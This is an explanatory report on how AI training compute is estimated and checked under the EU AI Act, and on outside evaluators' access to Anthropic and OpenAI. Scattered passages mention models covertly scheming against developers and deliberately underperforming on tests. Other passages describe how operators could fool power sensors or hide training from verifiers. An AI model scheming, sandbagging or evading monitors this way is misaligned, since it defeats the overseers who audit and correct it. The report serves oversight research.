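In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. If the generating model is the same size as the new one, each token the developer keeps takes 10 × 2 = 20 operations per parameter to produce and 6 to learn from, or 26 instead of 6. If such tokens made up a tenth of the training data, they would raise the total by a third. Someone who estimated compute from the token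 count without knowing how the developer made the data would miss this increase.

Read literally, the exemption for public data would allow a developer just above the threshold to lower its total by publishing the synthetic data it had used, without changing the model or its capabilities.

#### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning causes a similar problem, because the model has to produce its attempts before it can learn from them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and training on it took about 10¹¹. Counting only the training updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute. In language models, the later stages have usually taken much less compute than the main training. Erben and colleagues estimate that the stage in which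 Llama 3 405B learned from example answers took about 1% as much compute as its main training.

#### Merged models and failed runs

The largest disagreement concerns models built from other models. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10²⁵ FLOP each and uses them as the starting point for a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parts for each token. The European Commission would count the training of all ten, or 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the most expensive one, or 10²⁵ FLOP, because combining models this way uses abilities they already had and doesn't necessarily add new ones. They acknowledge that developers could exploit this rule by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. If the developer instead merged the ten models into a single set of parameters, Erben and colleagues would also count the training of all ten, counting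 any shared base model only once. Unlike the Commission, they would leave out the compute used to generate most synthetic data, because other developers could reuse the data.

The Commission's examples don't include a main training run that crashed and started again. The abandoned part presumably doesn't count, since it contributed nothing to the finished model. But its hours will still be in the developer's chip records unless someone removes them, so the hardware formula can easily overstate the total. Some developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again, which can add up to two operations per parameter to the usual six. The Commission doesn't count these repeated calculations, so the formula also overstates the total if the utilisation figure includes them.

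The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format, so using FP8 doesn't reduce V3's total.

### The EU's 30% margin

Providers may use any estimation method as long as the result is, in their best judgement, "accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". They also have to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission allows the margin because precise figures can be hard to get, for example when a provider estimates compute before training has finished.

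The 30% margin is a share of the reported figure, not of the true one. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 1.3 times as much, or 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and still be within the margin.

| Reported figure (FLOP) | Lowest true value | Highest true value | Side of the 10²⁵ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10²⁴ | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 9.1 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| 8 × 10²⁴ | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | Uncertain |
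| 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.56 × 10²⁵ | Uncertain |
| 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | 1.95 × 10²⁵ | Above |

The uncertain zone runs from about 7.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.43 × 10²⁵. The estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁴ for Nemotron 3 Ultra's main training stage is below that zone, but later stages or private synthetic data could raise the total into it.

The margin depends on the provider's own judgement of its accuracy. A provider that left out a whole category of work by mistake could sincerely believe that its figure was within 30%. Reading the margin as an error band would be a mistake, because nobody derived it from the errors in past reports and it has no probability attached, unlike the 90% that Epoch's labels are meant to achieve.

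A provider's freedom to choose a method also matters, because the average gap between the two formulas is larger than the margin. If one formula gave 8.5 × 10²⁴ and the other gave 1.4 times as much, or 1.19 × 10²⁵, a provider could find reasons to prefer the lower number. Erben and colleagues had recommended that providers report both results and use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. Here the mean would be 1.01 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. A large gap between the two results would also have been a sign to regulators that something was missing.

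### How far outside estimates miss

Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of Epoch's estimates with figures developers later disclosed, so the evidence is limited to individual cases, which show how estimates go wrong but not how often.

#### A fourfold error for DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek made R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, by training V3 further with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI noted that people discussing R1 often confused this stage with V3's earlier training. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate by Erdil (2025) that the later training took about 20% of R1's total compute.

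DeepSeek later disclosed that training R1 had cost the equivalent of $294,000, on top of about $6 million for V3, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. *DeepSeek R1*, a web page on the model's technical details, lists 147,000 H800 hours. That is 5% of the combined chip hours for V3 and R1, so the earlier estimate of R1's share was about four times too high. The comparison isn't exact, because chip hours aren't the same as FLOP and chips may run at a different utilisation in reinforcement learning.

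The error had a much smaller effect on R1's total. If the later stage had been 20% of the whole, the total would have been 1.25 times V3's compute, but the disclosed hours put it at 1.05 times. A fourfold error in one part therefore made the total about 19% too high. As reinforcement learning takes up more of the training, the same mistake will distort the total more.

Even the 5% depends on whether the training of R1-Zero, an experimental model that came before R1, counts towards R1. That training took 101,000 of the 147,000 hours. Without it, the later stage shrinks to 46,000 hours, or 1.6% of the total.

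#### Estimates built on guesses

When a developer doesn't disclose a model's size, one guess about it can decide whether the model appears to be above or below a legal threshold. Epoch AI published an estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GLM-4, a Chinese model from 2024. The developer had said that it trained its GLM-4 models on "ten trillions of tokens", but Epoch AI acknowledges in its notes that the 200 billion parameters in the calculation came from a speculative estimate elsewhere that gave no source. With 150 billion parameters, the result would be 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold.

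When even the amount of training data is secret, Epoch AI can estimate compute from benchmark scores. It uses models whose compute is known to fit a curve for each benchmark showing how scores rise with compute, then finds the compute that would normally produce the new model's scores. This assumes that the new model was trained about as efficiently as the others. The estimate will be too high if the developer has found a more efficient way to train or if the benchmark scores are inflated. Epoch combines many benchmarks and can restrict the comparison to models of similar efficiency, which reduces the problem. It also warns researchers not to use these estimates to study how compute affects scores, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

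#### An 88-fold correction

The largest documented error is older and concerns carbon emissions. An outside team had estimated the emissions from an automated search that Google ran to design a language model called the Evolved Transformer. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) reduced that estimate by a factor of 88. Most of them worked at Google, so they knew what the search had involved and which chips and data centre it had used, but Google also had an interest in a lower number.

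Emissions depend on much more than the number of operations, so the factor of 88 isn't a guide to errors in compute figures. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, the same 1.61 × 10¹⁹ FLOP produced 0.1357 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent on ordinary processors in an average US data centre. On Google's own chips in Iowa, it produced 0.0032 tonnes after deducting the company's purchases of clean energy, a 42-fold difference. The 88-fold error does show how far off an estimate can be when outsiders have to assume average conditions for an unusual run.

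In both the R1 and the Google case, the outsiders' figure was too high. These cases are weak evidence that outsiders usually overestimate, because a developer has more reason to correct a figure that makes it look wasteful than one that makes it look efficient.

### What is public about the models of 2026

Some developers still publish totals, but mostly for models far from the frontier. The 2026 reports for Thomson-1.0-Large and EngGPT2 give FLOP figures, each less than a twentieth of the EU threshold. NVIDIA published the inputs for calculating a total for a much larger model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. The leading closed models, such as GPT-6 Astra, appear to have no public total, and no public parameter and token counts from which to calculate one.

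Outsiders instead have information about spending. Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists a November 2026 analysis which found that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of the year. Estimating any one model's training compute from that total is hard, because the money also pays for experiments and for answering customers' requests. At the $2 per hour and 35% utilisation from the DeepSeek example, $10 billion would buy about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If one model's training took between 1% and 50% of that, its total would be between 6 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The whole range is above the EU threshold, but it is far too wide for comparing one developer's model with another's.

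According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must keep technical documentation that covers the computational resources they used, and give it on request to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models. They don't have to publish it.

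## How can an outsider check a declared compute figure?

To check a developer's compute, an outsider has to confirm the size of the declared training runs and rule out undeclared ones. The two tasks need different evidence, because a developer could prove every operation behind one published total while training a second model elsewhere. Erben and colleagues propose methods for both. They expect only one, logging on the chips themselves, to be highly effective against every kind of cheating, and the technology for it doesn't exist yet.

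A rating of one stated figure depends mainly on the first task. Undeclared runs affect the rating when they were part of the declared model's training, such as a reinforcement learning stage that the developer left out of its total.

### Comparing the developer's own numbers

The easiest check is to compare the results of the hardware and architecture formulas. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence of non-compliance. The check requires only documents that EU regulators can already request, and it catches mistakes and careless lies.

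A tenfold limit is lenient. Suppose a developer used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reported its chip hours truthfully, but understated its training tokens so that the architecture formula gave 8 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU threshold. The two estimates would differ by a factor of about six, so the gap wouldn't count as evidence. A threefold limit would catch this case and should flag few honest developers, whose two estimates can differ by up to a factor of two.

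A developer that altered all its inputs consistently could stay within any limit. Regulators could add a third estimate based on energy use, but it would be independent only if the readings came from the electricity supplier.

### Cloud companies' records

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which record each customer's use for billing. A record of tens of thousands of fast-linked chips running for weeks is good evidence of a large training run. It also gives an upper limit on the run's size, though a loose one, because the customer may have used some of the time for other work.

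A developer can defeat a check against cloud companies' records by splitting a run among several companies or by using its own data centres. The records are also less independent if the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group, as they do at Google. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU couldn't easily compel disclosure. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud companies for the records and offer them as proof.

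### Re-running part of the training

A verifier can also repeat some of the declared training. Repeating all of it would take as much compute as the original run, so *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes tests that need less compute. The developer gives the verifier a training transcript containing the data, code, settings and checkpoints (copies of the model's parameters saved at intervals). The verifier then takes four steps.

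1. Check the starting point. The developer must derive the initial parameters and the order of the data from a number calculated from the data itself. Changing one bit of the data changes the whole order, which makes it very hard to construct a false transcript that ends in the same model.
2. Test the model's memory. A model does unusually well on text it has just trained on. The verifier samples 1% of the data from each segment between checkpoints and looks for this effect at the right checkpoint.
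3. Look for jumps. An unusually large change in the parameters between two checkpoints can mean that the developer added data or spliced two runs together.
4. Re-run the suspicious segments and a few random ones, and compare the results with the reported checkpoints.

The new tests use 1.3% as much compute as the original training run, not counting re-run segments. In the main experiments, the team trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so re-running each segment would add about 5.6% of the original training compute.

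Overstated compute is easier to catch than understated compute. A developer that overstates compute reports training data the model never saw, which the memory test can reveal. A developer that understates compute leaves out some of the data it trained on, and the verifier can't test for data it doesn't have. Re-running the affected segment would expose the extra data, but the verifier has to pick the right segment. If the developer hid extra data in two of 18 segments without causing a visible jump, re-running three random segments would catch this only 31% of the time.

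Choi and colleagues also note that a developer might disguise a jump by temporarily using a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment) than it reported. They add that the protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because nobody can fix the order of the data before the model has produced it.

#### Exact re-runs

In the 2023 protocol, the verifier has to accept small differences between the original run and the re-run. Computers round after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and different chips add numbers in different orders. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) removed these differences by forcing one order on all hardware, which is somewhat slower. Anyone can re-run a step of its 1.6-billion-parameter model on an ordinary computer and should get the same result to the last bit. No single auditor could repeat the whole run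 this way, so the plan is for many people to check different steps.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) did something similar for fine-tuning. Its system exactly reproduced all 2,100 steps tested on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and changed the models' accuracy at predicting the next token by at most 0.011 percentage points.

These models are far smaller than frontier models. According to *OVIG* (2026), exact re-runs are hard to combine with training optimised for speed, and cryptographic proofs of training still require a lot of computation at scale. Secrecy is another obstacle. Gensyn, the company behind Open-1B, published its data and code, which leading developers won't do. They might instead agree to re-runs inside a sealed computing cluster that both sides trust, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

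### What a site's power and chips can show

Large training runs need large data centres, which are hard to hide. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators map these data centres using companies' announcements, mandatory reports, chip sales, energy data and satellite images. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 NVIDIA H100 processors. Sales records are a promising source because few factories can make advanced chips, though buyers may resell chips and nobody has a complete list of those already sold.

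Power and running time put a ceiling on a site's compute. Suppose a data centre draws 100 megawatts for 90 days and each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. The site can then run about 71,000 chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, puts an H100's peak speed at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a 16-bit format, so the most the site could have done is

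71,000 × 10¹⁵ × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

An 8-bit format would roughly double this ceiling, as would chips that did twice as much work per watt. The ceiling doesn't show what the site was used for. Over the 90 days, it could have been used to train one enormous model, 55 models at the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or none if it only answered customers' requests. At full speed, the site would pass the threshold in less than two days.

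For small developers, the ceiling is more useful. A site drawing half a megawatt couldn't have exceeded about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the same period, even in an 8-bit format. If the developer had no other chips, its claim to be below the threshold would be correct.

A verifier can also subtract declared work from the ceiling, a method called compute accounting. Suppose a site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip hours available in 90 days, and the verifier confirms that declared work used 20.4 million. The remaining 1.2 million hours aren't enough for a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take at least 1.4 million hours even in an 8-bit format. But the developer could have used them for up to 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of unreported training on a declared model. If it had reported 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that model, the true total could be well above the 10²⁵ threshold. Accounting can therefore rule out a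 separate undeclared run of that size at a site without confirming the size of a declared one.

Reporting rules that cover only the largest sites can miss other important ones. A US executive order that is no longer in force required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. A cluster a tenth of that size, running at 40% utilisation, could reach the EU threshold in about a month.

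### Customers, employees and benchmark scores

Regulators could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of compute, much as banks identify customers to prevent money laundering. This could reveal a developer that hasn't reported any model. A developer might evade the rules by renting through several shell companies, so they would probably need to cover the customers' real owners. As with the billing records, this would need cooperation from countries outside the EU.

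Benchmark scores can also hint at a false or missing compute figure. If a model with a declared 10²⁴ FLOP performs like models trained with 10²⁶, a regulator has reason to question the declaration. Erben and colleagues suggest using benchmarks to spot-check models that are supposedly well below the threshold. The main weaknesses are that this can raise false alarms about unusually efficient models and that a developer could avoid suspicion by making its model do badly on the tests.

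Employees may know about false figures and secret runs. The EU's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. How well they work depends on how many people know about the deception and how loyal those people are. A developer could reduce the risk of being reported by telling only a few employees how it calculated the total, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that a figure is right.

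### Meters and sensors beside the chips

Chips have built-in activity counters, but the operator's software reads them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) points out that an operator could replay readings from permitted work while running something else. A meter that the verifier owns avoids this problem.

Even an accurate power meter gives only a rough measure of compute, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and where the data is stored. Suppose the declared work could take anywhere from 80 to 100 megawatt-hours. An operator that completes it with 80 can use another 20 on hidden work, and the total will still be within the expected range.

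Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this effect on NVIDIA A100 processors. In the worst case, power readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format, such as an 8-bit one.

The 116% is a cautious upper limit, but the team also found a schedule that hid at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% when the verifier could re-run the declared work under observed conditions and other restrictions were added. If that share applied to the 10,000 H100s above, it would be 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 90 days, nearly half the EU threshold. The calculation assumes that the declared work took place, which a meter can't confirm.

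Sensors are better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. Training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as only processing it, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), so training is difficult to disguise completely. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one H200 processor and recorded the current during permitted work. Software flagged any later signal that didn't match those recordings. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, including training disguised in five ways. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

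An operator can defeat this monitor by corrupting the recordings used to set its alarm level. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of these recordings completely hid one kind of disguised training. The monitor still recognised undisguised training and raised no false alarms, so a simple test wouldn't have revealed the problem. Kimpson's experiment also used one chip and a 168-million-parameter model, and it didn't test an operator that adapts its disguise to the monitor. Even a perfect version would show only that training took place, so a verifier would still need another way to count the operations.

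### Logs kept by the chips

Shavit proposed a system that connects each chip to the model it helped train. The chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses at random times, saves the part of the model held in the chip's memory, and stores a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of it. Because the times are random, the developer can't predict a save and swap in a harmless model just before it.

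Inspectors use a register of chip owners to pick chips at random. They check each chip's serial number, look for tampering and read the stored hashes. The developer must then produce a training transcript that accounts for each hash, and the inspectors test the transcript with methods like those of Choi and colleagues. A developer that can't explain a hash comes under suspicion.

Inspectors wouldn't need to visit every chip. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and secretly spreads a run of 10²⁵ FLOP over a year. At full speed, the run would occupy about 314 chips, so a randomly chosen chip has a 0.31% chance of being one of them. If chips save a snapshot every ten days on average, there is a 95% chance that a chip in the run saved at least one in the past 30 days. Each inspection therefore has about a 0.30% chance of finding evidence, and 771 inspections over the year would give a 90%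 chance of at least one hit:

1 − (1 − 0.0030)⁷⁷¹ ≈ 0.90.

Snapshots taken before a run passes the threshold wouldn't show a violation, so this guarantee applies only to runs that reach twice the threshold.

The arithmetic is encouraging, but the system depends on an accurate register of chips and on firmware that even a government couldn't secretly alter. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. Chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no simple way for firmware to distinguish this work from AI training. Until someone solves that problem, some chips would have to be exempt, and a developer could use those for a secret training run.

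### Which methods work today

| Method | Runs it can check | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing estimates | Declared | Usable if the developer discloses the inputs |
| Cloud companies' records | Declared | The data exists, but access needs consent or new law |
| Identifying cloud customers | Undeclared | Feasible, but needs international cooperation |
| Mapping data centres | Undeclared | Usable for rough ceilings |
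| Inference from benchmark scores | Both | Usable for spot checks |
| Whistleblowers | Both | Usable |
| Partial re-runs | Declared | Demonstrated on small models, with full cooperation |
| Power and current sensors | Both | Laboratory research |
| Chip logs | Both | Proposal |

Baker and colleagues expect the chip- and sensor-based methods to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. Journalists and database editors can't demand records, so for now they can only compare what the developer has published with benchmark scores and rough upper limits from public data. For a closed frontier model, they could spot an impossible total this way, but they couldn't tell 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP from 6 × 10²⁶.

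## Who can check a safety claim from inside, and what does the law require?

A developer's own records could settle most doubts about its figures, but outsiders see them only if the developer agrees or a law requires it. As of late 2026, nearly all inside access is voluntary. Developers choose their evaluators and can usually remove confidential material from what they publish. Some laws punish false statements about safety, but they cover a limited set of figures.

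### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies. At each higher level, auditors see more and rely less on what the company tells them. The last column gives each level's readiness, as the proposal described it in January 2026.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, run remotely with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; statements from the company | Already |
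| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and test logs, compute allocation records, internal safety documents, staff from several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their weights; training data; detailed logs; internal messages about safety; all relevant staff | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, across all infrastructure; buildings and staff at short notice | Possibly late 2027 |

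The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume that significant investment begins soon, and AAL-2 also needs agreed methods and better ways to protect trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. By their own loose estimates, AAL-1 costs $300,000–600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and the top two levels cost several million dollars a year. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, which may make them more inclined to recommend audits.

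#### What each level would reveal about one figure

Suppose an auditor wants to check the 0% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra's attacks on unauthorised targets. At AAL-1, the auditor would run its own hacking tests, try briefly to provoke bad behaviour, and interview a few key staff. If Astra attacked a forbidden target, the auditor would have good reason to doubt the 0%. If it didn't, the auditor still couldn't tell whether OpenAI had run its test several ways and published the best result. Auditors at this level largely accept the company's statements as true, and they can miss abilities that only skilled elicitation would reveal.

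Starting at AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's internal evaluations to confirm that the company conducted them as described. They also look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming, and check that the model they are testing is the one customers get. Brundage and colleagues expect this to reveal careless work and cherry-picked results in the areas examined.

But a sample can easily miss a wrong figure. If five of a company's 100 evaluations gave wrong results and the auditor reruns ten at random, the chance of picking at least one of the five is only 42%. The auditor also assumes at this level that the company isn't actively deceiving it. AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits can therefore find mistakes but are unlikely to find fraud, so a clean result is weak evidence that nobody lied.

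At AAL-3, auditors watch major decisions as the company makes them and can examine any system. They should detect most concealment, but a company that had compromised the monitoring equipment might still fool them. AAL-4 is meant to withstand even compromised equipment. Several teams would work independently, test samples of the hardware for tampering, make unannounced inspections, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing. The company might still cheat in a way nobody had thought of.

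The lower levels are even less useful for checking claims about training compute. An AAL-2 auditor would see records of how the company allocated its chips, but Brundage and colleagues say that auditors at lower levels will probably have to take claims about compute on trust. They expect auditors to find large undisclosed training runs only at AAL-3, and only if the accounting of chip use is good enough.

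Even a correct audit can mislead readers if they apply it too widely. A company may have dozens of versions of a model, some without the public version's safeguards, and a small change to a filter or tool can alter how a product behaves. An audit's conclusion can go out of date within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want each audit to list the conditions under which its conclusion holds and to expire when those conditions change.

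### What evaluators could see before September 2026

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has used such tests since GPT-4. By GPT-5, outside teams were using their own methods to test for hacking, deception and the planning of laboratory work, among other things. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes among its testers. It had given outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates. OpenAI said it reports testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so the company decides what is relevant.

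The two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test unreleased models by agreement with the developers and can't order a company to hand one over. It is often unclear what these agreements allow a tester to see and publish. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant inside access through individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

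METR had more access for its pilot study of early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and information on how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and says the companies then approved which non-public information it could disclose. The public learned some things it wouldn't otherwise have known, but readers can't tell what the companies withheld.

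Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, meaning that they covertly work against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model couldn't have caught problems like the July attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside a company long before its release, and the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model can't assess.

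### METR's access to Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has come closer to keeping that promise. On October 15 it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive such access.

METR's team has six people, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing what they cover. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what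 evaluators published because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. The restriction on model design matters for compute figures because the architecture formula needs the number of active parameters. METR could still use the hardware formula if it saw the chip records, but the public might not see the result. Anthropic gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to share publicly.

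Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If no review appears, readers won't know whether SecureBio found nothing worth reporting or Anthropic refused permission. Silence from METR would be easier to interpret, because METR doesn't need permission to publish.

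### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject and terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
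| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings |

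Transluce, a non-profit research lab, comes closest to checking OpenAI's safety figures. Under a pilot with OpenAI, its staff will review selected internal tests and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, so they can look for badly designed tests and misbehaviour that OpenAI's scoring missed. The pilot starts in early December and lasts only six weeks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab's access is "not comparable" to an employee's and that it plans a broader assessment in early 2027. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and can refuse their requests for further access, but Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

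The ban on publishing results about internal models could keep important findings from the public. If Transluce found that a test greatly understated deception in an unreleased model, it would have to leave that out of its public report. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see them.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will spend four months assessing specific claims, such as that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers. The pilot follows Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. The advantage is that the developer has to commit to a claim before anyone examines the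 evidence. However, these claims are conclusions rather than figures, so Apollo could reject one without finding an error in the developer's figures.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms for publishing. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The rule about employees' statements could matter more. If an engineer told Apollo that a team had run a test twelve times and reported only the best result, Apollo couldn't publish this unless it found the runs in the logs or OpenAI confirmed the account. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

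#### Why critics think the access is too narrow

Mowshowitz considers the four assessors good choices but doesn't think their terms meet the pledge that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

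The rule about unapproved contacts seriously weakens any search for false figures, because an employee who knows that a published number is wrong is unlikely to tell an assessor who must then inform the employer. A dispute in October may discourage employees further. OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this.

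OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, one of the principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. For a wrong figure, it would be better if the assessor also reported the original number, because readers who saw only the corrected one would never learn how often the company makes mistakes.

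### Money and independence

METR has said it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Transluce isn't taking payment for its OpenAI pilot either, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide the office and equipment. Declining payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator still needs to stay on good terms with the company.

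Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will evaluate Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Accenture and Anthropic also announced a partnership in December 2025 that includes a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is probably large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it still has a commercial reason to protect the partnership.

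Goodfire has a different kind of tie to OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. Such work may be very useful to OpenAI's researchers, but it makes Goodfire's assessment weaker evidence for outsiders.

Funding can also affect a benchmark before anyone runs it. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, didn't disclose the funding until OpenAI announced o3's score of about 25% in December 2024, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about the funding. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch kept some of them from OpenAI as an independent check.

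None of this shows that OpenAI misused the problems, and Epoch's own score for the released model was much lower, which a funder would not have wanted. But the late disclosure did harm, because people who read the 25% figure on the day of the announcement thought the test had no connection to OpenAI. An evaluator can work honestly for a company that funds it, but readers need to know about the funding when they see the figure.

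### What EU law requires

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. If those aren't enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself. The Commission can require access to the model through an API or access to its source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

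Article 101 sets the penalties, which the Commission has been able to impose since August 2, 2026. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. The same limit applies to a provider that refuses to give access to its model. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

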